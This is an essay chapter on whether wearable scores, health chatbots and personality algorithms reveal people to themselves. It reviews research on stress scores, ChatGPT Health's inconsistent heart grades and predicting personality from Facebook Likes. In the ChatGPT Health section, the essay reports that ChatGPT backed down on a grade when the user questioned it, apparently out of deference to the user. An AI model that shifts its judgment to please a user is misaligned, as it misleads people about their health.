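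Sensors and laboratory tests can detect things that people don't feel. One member of the Quantified Self, a professor of computer science, paid for his own blood tests and found signs of increasing inflammation. He eventually concluded that he had Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, although his doctor had examined him and disagreed. The experience convinced him that a doctor's question "how do you feel?" is next to useless. His case supports only the narrower conclusion that feeling is a poor guide to inflammation. The women with endometriosis, by contrast, got their diagnosis partly because they had kept a careful record of how they felt.

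### When the information is worth having

Even accurate information may not be worth collecting. In a post for the University of Oxford's *Practical Ethics* blog, the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger considers whether people have a duty to use trackers. The argument for such a duty is that people owe it to themselves to know themselves, because love and respect for anyone, including oneself, require knowing that person. She replies that this calls for substantial self-knowledge, in Cassam's sense, which devices rarely provide directly. Knowing the number of hairs on your head, for example, would not make you wiser or happier. She calls information "junk" when it is inaccurate, insignificant or impossible for its owner to see through.

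People can still infer something substantial about themselves from evidence that devices supply. In Leuenberger's example, a man rereads his old text messages, notices how distant he sounds, and uses the insight to become closer to the people he cares about. To conclude that he was aloof, he had to interpret the messages with some idea of what aloofness is and why it matters, much as Cassam's Woody had to interpret his urge to tidy his desk. Leuenberger thinks an honest talk with a friend will often teach people more than a device can.

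Leuenberger's *Track Thyself?* (2024) divides self-knowledge into impersonal, critical and relational kinds. Technology can provide plenty of impersonal self-knowledge, but the information tends to be worse for marginalized groups. For example, Schyvens and colleagues note that skin pigmentation can affect optical pulse sensors, and CHEST Physician reports that the accuracy of sleep trackers remains unclear in older people, people with other illnesses, and racially or ethnically diverse populations. Critical self-knowledge suffers because technology usually presents information in a form that is hard to question. Someone who doesn't know how her tracker calculated her sleep score can accept or ignore it, but she can't say which part is wrong.

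Relational self-knowledge concerns how other people define us, and Leuenberger thinks philosophers have neglected it. If others use a profile of a person to make decisions about her, she has a reason to want to see it even if it is inaccurate. A sleep score that stays on her phone adds little to this kind of self-knowledge, but it would add more if her football coach used it to choose the team.

By these standards, some parts of a sleep report deserve more weight than others. A month of bedtimes and approximate sleep durations is fairly reliable, easy to understand and useful to someone wondering why she is tired on Mondays. Mak and Wong, writing for the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, suggest that doctors also use tracker data modestly, to triage, motivate and monitor patients, and confirm any diagnosis with validated tests. Last night's minutes of deep sleep are much less reliable,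 and few wearers would know what to do about them. The sleep score deserves the least weight, because the wearer can't break it down into its components and nobody can check it.

Leuenberger's last concern is about who sets the standards. A few decades ago, hardly anyone knew how many steps they took in a day, and now many people try to reach a daily target. A few companies now have a large influence on which facts about themselves people consider important, and she thinks people should ask whose interests the resulting categories serve. A woman who sleeps for six hours and feels well might never have thought of herself as a bad sleeper if a manufacturer hadn't given six hours a low score.

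## A watch that reports its wearer's stress

Many watches that score sleep also score stress. A laboratory can measure how long people sleep, but no instrument independently measures how stressed they feel, so researchers have to ask them. Suppose a woman feels calm at her desk, but her watch shows "high stress". The watch may be wrong, she may be tenser than she realises, or the label may not mean what she thinks it means.

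### From heartbeats to a stress score

The heart doesn't beat perfectly regularly, even at rest. At about 60 beats a minute, four successive gaps between beats might last 1,000, 1,040, 980 and 1,010 milliseconds. *Heart-rate variability* measures how much these gaps differ. A common way to calculate it is to take the differences between neighbouring gaps (40, −60 and 30), square them, average the squares and take the square root, which here gives about 45 milliseconds. When a person relaxes, the "rest-and-digest" part of the nervous system slows the heart and makes the gaps more variable. When the "fight-or-flight" part takes over, the pulse speeds up and the gaps become more even.

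Garmin's watches convert these signals into a score from 0 to 100. According to *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*, an optical sensor records the pulse, and every three minutes an algorithm from the Finnish company Firstbeat uses heart-rate variability to estimate the balance between the two parts of the nervous system. Garmin treats a score of up to 25 as rest and one above 75 as high stress. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, note that Firstbeat has published too little about the algorithm for anyone to reproduce it.

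Many things besides distress speed up the heart and even out its rhythm. Exercise is one, so Garmin's algorithm stops scoring when it detects physical activity, but this doesn't always work. One person interviewed for *The Data-Expectation Gap* (Dritsa and Houben, 2025) had learned to ignore a Garmin that showed "100% stressed" during bike rides home. Posture and time of day may also affect the score. nextpit's *Your smartwatch doesn't know much about mental state* adds caffeine and excitement, and reports that Eiko Fried, one of Siepe's co-authors, once got a stress reading while happily catching up with someone at a wedding.

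### How well the score matches what people feel

Siepe and colleagues gave students in Dutch higher education a Garmin watch to wear for 85 days. Four times a day, an app asked them to rate the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the watch's stress scores over the half hour around each answer, and had enough data to analyse stress in 730 students. They wanted to know whether a student's score was higher than usual when that student felt more stressed than usual.

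The watch's stress score was only weakly related to how stressed its wearer felt. Each extra point of felt stress went with an extra 0.49 points on the watch's 100-point scale. A rise of one standard deviation in felt stress went with a rise of 0.026 standard deviations in the score, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers tried time windows from 15 minutes to four hours, placed before, around or after each answer, and the relationship stayed weak.

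For one person on one day, an association of that size is practically useless. If a student's felt stress went from none to the top of the scale, their score would rise by about three points on average. A typical student's scores varied by about 22 points around their own average, and evening scores were about 23 points higher than morning scores at the same level of felt stress.

Another way to see this is to ask how often an above-average reading comes at a moment of above-average stress. If one treats the standardised association *r* as an ordinary correlation between two normally distributed quantities, the probability is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. The table applies this formula to all three comparisons in the study. (Garmin's "body battery" is a score for remaining energy, so it should be low when people feel tired.)

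| Watch's measure | Student's rating | Standardised association | Chance that an above-average reading goes with the expected feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress score | "I feel stressed right now" | 0.026 | 50.8% |
| Body battery | "I feel tired right now" | −0.082 | 52.6% |
| Hours of sleep | "Last night, I slept well" | 0.26 | 58.4% |

A coin would be right 50 percent of the time.

These are averages, and the score may work better for some people. The relationship between score and stress varied so much that, if the statistical model's assumptions hold, about 35 percent of students tended to get lower scores when they felt more stressed. But even a student in the top 2.5 percent for the strength of this relationship could expect a rise of only about 18 points between no stress and maximum stress, less than the ordinary variation in a student's scores.

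The study measured felt stress with a single question, excluded people with moderate or severe depression, and included mostly students who reported little stress. The score might match felt stress more closely in people under greater strain.

Other studies have found that these devices are poor guides to felt stress. *Are you stressed or just excited?*, a preprint, followed 95 students in the Netherlands for 28 days and asked about their emotions five times a day. Garmin's score was higher when they felt strong or moderate positive emotions and lower when they felt calm or relaxed, but it was not associated with negative emotions. The preprint concludes that the name "Stress Score" misleads consumers.

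*Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables* (Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) examined overnight heart-rate variability rather than a stress score. For three months, 39 adults wore a Whoop band and answered daily yes-or-no questions. Their variability averaged 63.5 milliseconds when they reported stress and 63.1 when they didn't. Alcohol made a much larger difference, with averages of 54.5 when they reported drinking and 66.2 when they didn't. Caffeine made no difference, but the measurements were taken during sleep, so they can't show how coffee affects a stress score an hour later. The researchers, who work for PepsiCo, treated repeated answers from the same person as independent, so their analysis is weaker than Siepe's.

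*Assessing Minority Stress and Physiological Response Through Ecological Momentary Assessment and Sensors*, however, reviews recent studies of daily life and finds that heart-rate variability generally falls as felt stress rises, although the relationship is often weak. The pulse therefore probably carries a little information about felt stress, some of which may be lost when the watch calculates its score. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), plain heart rate was more strongly associated with self-reported stress than Garmin's score was.

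### Who is wrong when they disagree

The woman at her desk has first-person authority about whether she feels stressed. Doyle and Barz disagree about what it takes to overrule her, but on either view, a reading that barely correlates with felt stress is too weak to do so. Garmin also can't dismiss reports like hers whenever they disagree with the score, because it would need those reports to show that the score measures felt stress.

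But people can be wrong about their emotions, as Schwitzgebel was when his wife could see that he was angry about the dishes. Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *MEM-STRESS* that everyday stress builds up gradually and often goes unnoticed, and that people have limited insight into their bodily signals. *Assessing Minority Stress* also mentions a chest-strap study in which low heart rate variability and higher felt stress each predicted the other. If the body sometimes reacts first, a device might detect stress before its wearer does.

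This shows that a wearer can be wrong, but not that she is wrong when her watch disagrees with her. Schwitzgebel's wife could see his face and knew how he felt about housework, whereas the watch measures only a pulse. Shimgekar and colleagues seem to accept this. They built a chatbot that draws on data from a wearable ring and instructed it to prioritize the user's own account when it differs from the data.

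A third possibility is that neither is wrong, because "stress" can mean a state of the body or a feeling. Siepe and colleagues call this a "semantic gap", a term they take from earlier work. They cite a study in which the same model of Garmin watch recorded raised heart rates and stress scores after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. Similarly, the woman at her desk might be fighting off a cold. Her body would then be under strain while she felt calm, and she could accept the reading without changing her mind about how she feels.

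This explanation probably accounts for many disagreements, but it doesn't fully justify the score. Fried's body was aroused at the wedding, yet it would be odd to call it stressed. Siepe and colleagues also found signs that the score is a distorted measure even of arousal. About 57 percent of scores fell between 0 and 25, with a cluster at exactly 25, the highest value that Garmin classes as no stress. The researchers speculate that the company may want to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. Fried told Leiden University (2025) that researchers in his field call wearable data "objective", but that he doubts the label is right. He thinks the data are most useful when combined with what people report.

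The two meanings would cause less trouble if wearers distinguished between them. *On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis et al., 2018) surveyed 188 people and found strong interest in automatic stress and emotion tracking. Many respondents expected the tracking to measure their emotional experiences objectively.

### When people believe the reading

Hollis and colleagues then ran an experiment with 64 people. They measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly and, like heart rate, reflects many kinds of arousal. Some participants saw feedback that labeled their arousal "stressed", others saw it labeled "alert and engaged", and a third group saw it without a label.

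The labels changed how participants judged their own emotions. Dritsa and Houben summarise the result as more stress under the negative label and less under the positive one. Participants described ways of testing the system but still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgment because they believed that the system, which used a sensor on the skin, had privileged information about their emotions. Philosophers have usually attributed privileged access to the person who has the emotion.

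It isn't clear what the labels changed. Someone who reads that she is stressed may start to worry and so become stressed, or she may feel the same as before and choose a different word for it. People's judgments of their own emotions don't easily distinguish these possibilities. After false sleep feedback, people's reports of sleepiness changed much more than their reaction times did. Dritsa and Houben mention two related experiments. In one, people found random assessments of their mood plausible. In the other, false feedback showing a slower heartbeat made people less anxious during a stressful task.

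No one seems to have directly replicated Hollis's experiment, and studies of ordinary use suggest that people defer to their devices less readily outside the laboratory. Dritsa and Houben gave 16 people a Fitbit for three weeks and then interviewed them about readings that contradicted their feelings. Fourteen described ignoring such readings because they trusted themselves more. One said stress was "very subjective" and might not be measurable at all. But another, who had been feeling stressed, saw a normal heart rate and calmed down. The participants included a software developer and a data scientist, who may have been more sceptical than most wearers.

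In *Wearable stress feedback in daily life*, 26 people spent one week with a smartwatch and one without. Wearing it had no significant effect on their perceived stress or health anxiety. In interviews, some said it helped them notice and manage stress, while others had become more anxious or distrusted the readings. Opposite effects could have cancelled out in so small a group. Users' impressions were more favourable in the Canadian survey *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions*, where 44 percent thought their device had improved their stress levels, 4 percent thought it had made them worse, and about half had noticed no effect.

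The contrast with Hollis's experiment may depend on how sure people are of their feelings. Several of Dritsa and Houben's participants knew they had slept terribly, and a good sleep score only annoyed them. Someone who feels vaguely uneasy has less reason to doubt a reading and is also the most likely to consult one.

### Readings that make themselves true

If a calm person sees a high stress score, starts worrying and becomes stressed, the reading is self-fulfilling. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a broader version of this process, which he called *looping effects*. Classifying a quark doesn't change it, but people who learn how experts classify them may begin to think and act differently, and the experts may then have to revise the classification. Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality. When psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, patients had two or three personalities.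 Within a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists had come to regard large numbers as typical.

A stress score could produce a complete loop if the manufacturer adjusted its algorithm to match what wearers reported after seeing their scores. A self-fulfilling reading needs only the first half of the loop, in which the person changes. A reading can also defeat itself, as when the woman at her desk sees "high stress" and goes for a walk, after which she may feel better than she would have without the watch.

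Self-fulfilling readings make it hard to test a device by asking wearers whether it is right. Suppose a watch shows "stressed" on half of all days, chosen at random, and a man who never looks at it feels stressed on 40 percent of days. His feelings will match the reading half the time. Then he starts looking, and on a quarter of the days when the reading contradicts his feelings, he comes to agree with it. He now reports stress on 55 percent of the days marked "stressed", up from 40 percent, and reports feeling fine on 70 percent of the other days, up from 60 percent. His reports now match the readings on 62.5 percent of days, and he might think the watch has become more accurate, although its readings are still random. In Siepe's study, this effect would have strengthened the association between scores and feelings, so it can't explain why the association was so weak.

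*Mental AI*, a preprint posted in July 2026 without peer review, distinguishes external criteria from reflexive ones. An external criterion, such as body temperature or the repayment of a loan, keeps its meaning whether or not people accept the system's description of them. A reflexive criterion, such as a report of anxiety, depends partly on how people interpret and describe themselves. A system can influence either kind of outcome. A fever may fall because an app prompted someone to take a pill, but the thermometer still measures temperature the same way. With a reflexive criterion, the system may also change how the person measures the outcome. For example, she may start to use "anxious" for a feeling she used to call "restless".

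So when a user later agrees with a system, the system may have been right from the start, or it may have changed how she feels or only how she describes her feelings. The same doubt affects studies of devices that prompt people to attend to their bodies. In *Usability, Feasibility, and Effect of a Biocueing Intervention*, such prompts seemed to make young people more aware of negative emotions without reducing their stress. The prompts may have helped them notice emotions they already had, or may have led them to believe they had emotions they did not.

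*Mental AI* presents no new data and leaves open how large the effect is. Its logical point is that if a reading has influenced a report, however slightly, the report can't serve as an independent check on the reading. Researchers can avoid the problem by collecting reports before people see their scores, or by hiding the scores from a randomly chosen group and comparing the two groups. As with sleep, wearers can rate how stressed they feel before they look at the score.

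A score can also affect someone who doesn't believe it, if other people do. A manager who sees an employee's high stress readings might pass her over for a demanding project, even if she feels calm. Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't stop people from checking their own watches in private.

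## A chatbot that interprets years of wearable data

Someone who wears a tracker has to work out what a sleep or stress score means for her. Several companies now offer chatbots that do this interpretation. She connects the records from her watch, asks how she is doing, and gets a few paragraphs about her pulse and sleep, with suggestions for what to change. The chatbot relies on the same kinds of sensor readings as the scores, plus any medical records she shares and whatever she types.

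OpenAI began testing such a feature with a limited group in January 2026. According to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), it began offering the feature to adults in the United States on 23 July. Users can connect medical records and Apple Health, an iPhone app that stores readings from Apple Watches and many other devices. In the trial, more than 70 percent of health conversations took place outside the dedicated health section, so ChatGPT can now use the connected data in any conversation if the user allows it. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT may send an unprompted update when it detects a new trend, and the feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

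Google previewed a coach in its Fitbit app in October 2025 and began selling it worldwide on 19 May 2026, for $9.99 a month. The coach uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, and draws on sleep, exercise, food, menstrual cycles, location, weather and, in the United States, medical records. Google advertises it as "a coach that actually knows you". Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, also accepts fitness data from phones. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites digital coaches from the makers of the Oura ring and the Whoop band.

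### From readings to advice

*How we are building the personal health coach* (Patel and Thng, 2025) explains how Google's system answers the question "Do I get better sleep after exercising?" The system checks whether there is enough recent data, chooses measures of sleep and exercise, and compares the relevant days. It then compares the result with the user's normal figures and those of the wider population, and writes an answer that takes earlier conversations into account. When necessary, one component writes and runs code for the calculations.

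Mistakes can enter at every step, starting with the readings. Any one sensor can be wrong, and a long record has the added problem that people replace their devices. Suppose a man's resting heart rate stays at 60 for ten years, but the watch he wears for the first five years reads two beats too low and its replacement reads three too high. A program that correctly averages each half of the decade will find a rise from 58 to 63, even though his heart rate hasn't changed.

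Gaps in the record also cause problems. *From data to action* points out that a missing day may mean that the person took the device off, that it failed to sync, or that she lost interest. If she tends to leave her watch on the charger after late parties, her average night's sleep will look longer than it is.

The answer also depends on which measures the chatbot uses. "Am I getting fitter?" could be answered using steps or resting heart rate, and the two may lead to different answers. Some figures never reach the chatbot. OpenAI warns that another app's sleep score may not transfer, so ChatGPT may be explaining a different number from the one shown on the user's wearable.

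Turning the results into prose requires judging which differences matter and what caused them. Xie, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, warn that a model trained on wellness material may treat normal variation as illness, or rely on out-of-date results. Advice requires more information, some of which may be missing from the record. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot analyzes a diabetic patient's glucose readings and suggests more insulin, but her doctor advises against it because she has recently had episodes of low blood sugar that the monitor missed.

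Small error rates add up over many steps. If each of five steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, all five succeed only 59 percent of the time.

### Grades from F to B

In January 2026, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, gave the trial version of ChatGPT Health a decade of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026) reprints his account. He asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and ChatGPT gave him an F. He panicked, went for a run and sent the report to his doctor, who disagreed with the grade and told him his risk of a heart attack was very low. Fowler wrote that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong.

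When Fowler questioned the grade, ChatGPT backed down, perhaps only because chatbots tend to agree with their users. It offered to give a more useful score if he connected his medical records. He did, asked it to grade his cardiovascular health over the decade, and got a D.

Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the analysis "baseless". ChatGPT had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but it relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen that a body can use during exercise. Measuring VO2 max properly requires a treadmill and a mask. Independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates can be low, by an average of 13 percent. ChatGPT also emphasised heart-rate variability, which Topol considers too fuzzy to be the main basis for a judgment.

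Fowler repeated the question about his heart and longevity several times, and the grade swung between F and B. These swings are better evidence of inconsistency than the earlier move from F to D, which came after he had changed both the question and the data. In some conversations, ChatGPT lost track of his age and gender or left out recent blood tests it could have used. Claude's grades ranged from C to B−.

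OpenAI told Fowler it couldn't reproduce the wide swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently between conversations, and that the company was working to make the answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said variation is inherent in chatbots.

Fowler tested one man's data and doesn't report how many times he asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from his experience. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* contrasts his experience with that of a US health official's daughter, who has a rare disease. OpenAI has also replaced the version he used. In July, the company reported that physicians had tested the new version extensively and that its newer models did better on a test of difficult health tasks. The announcement gives no figure for how much answers vary when someone repeats a question.

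### What repeating a question can show

Suppose that Fowler's heart deserved one particular grade. Neither his heart nor his data changed between attempts, so every other grade was wrong. If he had asked twenty times and received six Cs, five Ds, five Fs and four Bs, at least fourteen of the answers would have been wrong whatever the right grade was, because the most common grade came up only six times. In general, the share of correct answers can't be larger than the share of the most common answer. Even if any grade within one step of the right one counted as correct, some of the answers would still be wrong, because no grade is within one step of both F and B.

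A source therefore must be consistent to be reliable. If Fowler had deserved a B and received one on his first attempt, that would have been luck even by externalist standards, because the same question might have produced an F a minute later.

OpenAI's reply suggests that an F and a B might both be fair, because "Grade my heart" is a vague request and an answer that gives more weight to fitness may reasonably differ from one that gives more weight to the risk of a heart attack. But someone who sees only the letter can't tell what it is based on. Researchers can at least check an estimate of heart attack risk by following people with similar records and counting how many have a heart attack. Topol told Fowler that this kind of analysis has to link body data to people's eventual health. There is no such standard for a grade that mixes fitness, risk and longevity.

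However, consistency isn't enough for reliability, since a program that gave everyone a C would also be consistent. Claude's grades varied less than ChatGPT's, but Claude relied on some of the same analysis that Topol had criticised. Fowler's doctor included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease, in his next blood test, but neither chatbot had suggested testing for it.

*AI in respiratory care* provides an example with known answers. Researchers asked six chatbots the same 60 two-choice questions every day for a week, and the scores showed no trend from day to day. Gemini 3's score was steady, but it still got 44 of its 420 answers wrong, making between four and nine mistakes each day.

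Repeating a question is better at exposing errors than at confirming answers. *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* describes a method that compares several answers to the same prompt and treats disagreement as a sign that the model has made something up. It cautions that agreement doesn't show that the answers are correct. Ten answers that all rely on the same low estimate of VO2 max amount to one piece of evidence. Asking twenty times and taking the most common grade would have reduced the random variation in Fowler's results, but not the shared error.

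### Tests of models built for health data

Google's researchers have tested specialised models under more controlled conditions than Fowler's. *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching* (Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes PH-LLM, a version of Gemini with extra training in sleep and fitness. Budhraja (2026), writing for the health-data company Sahha, reports that PH-LLM's exam scores were 79 percent in sleep medicine, compared with 76 for human experts, and 88 percent in fitness, compared with 71.

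PH-LLM also predicted how people would rate their own sleep and wrote advice for 857 case studies. According to an earlier account, *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model* (2024), ordinary Gemini's fitness advice was nearly as good as the experts', and the extra training narrowed the experts' lead on sleep. But the case studies used data that had already been summarised, so they didn't test several of the steps where errors can enter. Another Google system, PHIA, did its own calculations, but *Transforming Wearable Data into Personal Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (2024) acknowledges that no health experts assessed whether its recommendations were valid.

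Heydari, Gu and colleagues tested more of the chain in *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (2026), the version of their work that Nature published in October. Their system divides the work among language models acting as a data analyst, a health expert and a coach. They compared the analyst and the health expert with ordinary Gemini 2.0 models, using records from a study of 1,165 Fitbit users for much of the testing.

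For vague questions such as "am I getting more fit?", the agent's plans for analysing the data earned 76 percent of the available points and Gemini's earned 54 percent. The gap was widest in checking whether there was enough data, where the agent scored 67 percent and Gemini 5 percent. The agent's code passed 76 percent of tests on the first attempt, compared with 58 percent for Gemini's. With up to five attempts, the agent's code passed 79 percent.

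Five doctors also judged summaries of 30 participants' health. They rated 65 percent of the agent's summaries as useful or very useful, compared with 30 percent of Gemini's. They found little or no potential for harm in 83 percent of the agent's summaries, mild harm in 15 percent and moderate to severe harm in 2 percent. No doctor wrote summaries for comparison, so the results show that the agent did better than a plain chatbot, but not that it matches a doctor. Gemini 2.0 was also an old model by the time the paper appeared, although the researchers found that their design improved data analysis and diagnosis with other models too.

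The 2025 preprint also reports a test of whole conversations. A Gemini model played 50 people, based on participants' records, and talked to three systems: the full agent, a system that merged separate answers from the three specialists, and a single general-purpose agent. Twenty ordinary wearable users and five experts in coaching and digital health read the transcripts without knowing which system produced them, and ranked the responses by quality.

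| System | Ranked best by ordinary users | Ranked best by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 49.1% | 80.0% |
| Merged answers | 24.6% | 15.6% |
| Single agent | 26.3% | 4.4% |

Ordinary users saw little difference between the two weaker systems, but experts put the single agent last in 67 percent of their rankings and the merged answers last in 25 percent. Heydari and colleagues suggest that users may value a single coherent story, while experts are better at analyzing an answer critically. However, the readers were judging advice to somebody else, and might have been more critical of claims about their own lives.

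### Whether an explanation gives a reason

An explanation supports a grade only if it is more likely to accompany a right grade than a wrong one. In terms of odds:

odds that the grade is right, after reading = odds before reading × (chance of such an explanation if the grade is right ÷ chance of such an explanation if it is wrong)

If a chatbot can justify an F and a B equally smoothly from the same data, the fraction for smoothness is about 1 and the odds don't change, though the reader may still feel more confident. Xie and colleagues warn that the fluency of these systems may exceed the reliability of their reasoning, and that different apps may give the same person coherent accounts that contradict one another. Nguyen's worry about the false clarity of numbers seems to apply at least as well to a story that uses the reader's own numbers.

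One of Heydari and colleagues' tests suggests that users' trust in an answer could easily diverge from its accuracy. Seventeen ordinary users judged answers to 50 health questions that included details such as age or an existing illness. They found 97 percent of the health-expert agent's answers trustworthy and only 39 percent of ordinary Gemini's. Yet they judged Gemini's answers slightly better grounded in the data, by 99 percent to 96. The agent could search for sources and cite them, and the users preferred its citations in 77 percent of comparisons. A good citation is a reason to believe a general medical claim, but it can't show that the claim applies to the reader.

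An explanation can also help people judge a conclusion by showing what it was based on. Topol could say what was wrong with the grade because ChatGPT had mentioned VO2 max and heart-rate variability. An F alone would have given him nothing to examine. Fowler found another problem himself. ChatGPT had told him to ask his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate, but when he later asked for a chart, he saw that the rate jumped whenever he got a new watch. He liked using ChatGPT for charts and for narrow questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children. The step counts contain the answer to such a question, and he was in a good position to interpret it.

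*Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026) argues that the examples used to train such systems should match individual records and be traceable to the evidence behind the guidance. A user could check a statement like "you averaged 6.2 hours over the last 41 nights, with 12 nights missing", but could do little with "your body is struggling to recover". Fowler's bad grade was also traceable, since it rested largely on a VO2 max figure in his records, but he needed a cardiologist to tell him how little he should rely on that figure.

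## Algorithms that judge personality from digital traces

Fowler could catch one of ChatGPT's mistakes by looking at a chart of his pulse, but a mistaken description of someone's character is harder to catch because no instrument measures character. Researchers and companies still infer character from the traces people leave online, such as the pages they like, the posts they write and the questions they ask chatbots. Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves?*, collects claims that algorithms already know people better than people know themselves, or soon will. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2014 that Google would know its users better than their partners do, and perhaps better than the users know themselves.

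"Better" can mean several things. An algorithm might detect something about a woman before she notices it, draw on more of her life than she can remember, or be unaffected by her vanity. It could have all these advantages and still be wrong about her. A more direct test is to pick a trait and see whether her judgment or the algorithm's is closer to the truth, but the truth is hard to establish.

### Facebook Likes

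The best-known evidence comes from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). The researchers used data from 86,220 volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes and answered a 100-item questionnaire measuring the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). They calculated how much weight to give each Like when predicting each trait. Liking Salvador Dalí or meditation, for instance, was associated with high openness. The researchers then used Likes to predict the scores of volunteers whose answers they had not used to set the weights.

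Some volunteers also asked friends or relatives to judge them on a 10-item questionnaire. The computer's predictions correlated 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for the friends' and relatives' judgments. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, a press release about the study, the computer needed 10 Likes to outdo a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, too few for the computer to outdo a spouse.

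The computer also had an advantage over the friends because the researchers had fitted it to thousands of other people's self-ratings. Its weights reflected how people who like Dalí tend to describe themselves, while a friend filling in the short questionnaire had only an impression of one person.

The result was also better than most. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*, a meta-analysis of attempts to predict personality from Facebook data, found an average correlation of 0.34, which it described as moderate at best and too low for assessing individuals.

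### Diaries, interviews and chat logs

Large language models can judge personality from ordinary text, often without special training. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models people's daily video diaries or recordings of them saying whatever was on their minds. The models' scores agreed with the speakers' self-ratings at least as well as friends' ratings usually do, and the average of all seven agreed most closely. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health.

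The University of Michigan's announcement of the finding, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, suggests that AI may understand people better than their close friends and family do. It later acknowledges that the study of just over 160 people did not test this. The comparison with friends relied on levels of agreement from earlier research.

Other studies have found much weaker agreement. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), three models read 555 interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences. The models gave consistent scores when the researchers repeated the test, but the highest correlation with self-ratings was 0.27. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites two earlier studies with correlations between 0.25 and 0.40. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, general-purpose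 models did worse than models customised for the task. Wright's better results may be partly due to averaging seven models, and partly to the diaries, in which people talked about their lives day after day.

People also reveal their personalities to chatbots while asking for something else. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026, *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 users and trained a small language model to sort the users into three levels of each personality trait. The model beat the baseline in multiple cases, though not in all. Its accuracy for extraversion was 44 percent higher than the baseline when it used conversations about relationships and personal reflection. This is a relative gain, so if the baseline were right one time in three, the model would be right about 48 percent of the time.

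The formula used earlier for stress scores also makes these correlations easier to compare. It gives the chance that a person the judge rates above average on a trait also rates herself above average.

| Judge and evidence | Correlation with self-rating | Chance of agreeing on "above average" |
|---|---|---|
| Computer, Facebook Likes (2015) | 0.56 | 69% |
| Friends, short questionnaire (2015) | 0.49 | 66% |
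| Computer, Facebook data (average of many studies) | 0.34 | 61% |
| Language models, interviews (best result, 2025) | 0.27 | 59% |

Users cannot easily tell which predictions are bad. 360info reports that one model often expressed high confidence in judgments based on too little text.

### Whose answer counts as right

In all these comparisons, researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a questionnaire the person filled in. If a woman gives herself 4 out of 5 for conscientiousness and the algorithm gives her 3, they count the difference as the algorithm's error, even if she has missed every deadline this year. By this measure, no algorithm can be more accurate than the person's own answers. Youyou and colleagues' main result therefore shows that a computer predicted people's self-descriptions better than their friends did. Some of the friends' apparent errors may have been correct judgments.

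A fair comparison between an algorithm's score and a person's self-rating needs a third measure, such as recorded behaviour, later life events or ratings by people who know her. The algorithm's score is more accurate only if it predicts that measure better than her self-rating does. Youyou and colleagues also ran this test, and for some outcomes the computer's personality scores predicted them better than the volunteers' self-ratings did. This is the study's best evidence for the claim that algorithms know people better than people know themselves.

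This evidence supports less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, the computer's "extraversion" score is a weighted sum of Likes, and some Likes may be directly connected with the outcome. If people who like a nightclub's page tend to be extraverted and also tend to take drugs, the score may predict drug use because it counts that Like, even if it measures extraversion poorly. Second, a personality questionnaire captures only a little of what people know about themselves. A woman knows whether she takes drugs, even though her rating of her own conscientiousness may be a weak guide to whether she does.

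Research by the psychologist Simine Vazire suggests that the best judge of someone's personality depends on the trait. In a 2010 study, 165 people rated themselves, and friends and strangers also rated them. Vazire compared the ratings with the participants' results on behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits, while their friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, such as intelligence and creativity. All three groups judged traits such as talkativeness about equally well.

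Vazire explains the pattern by how visible a trait is and how much people care about having it. Anxiety is mostly hidden from others, so the anxious person has the best evidence of it. Anyone can hear how much someone talks. Friends can also see signs of intelligence, but people have a strong motive to overestimate their own.

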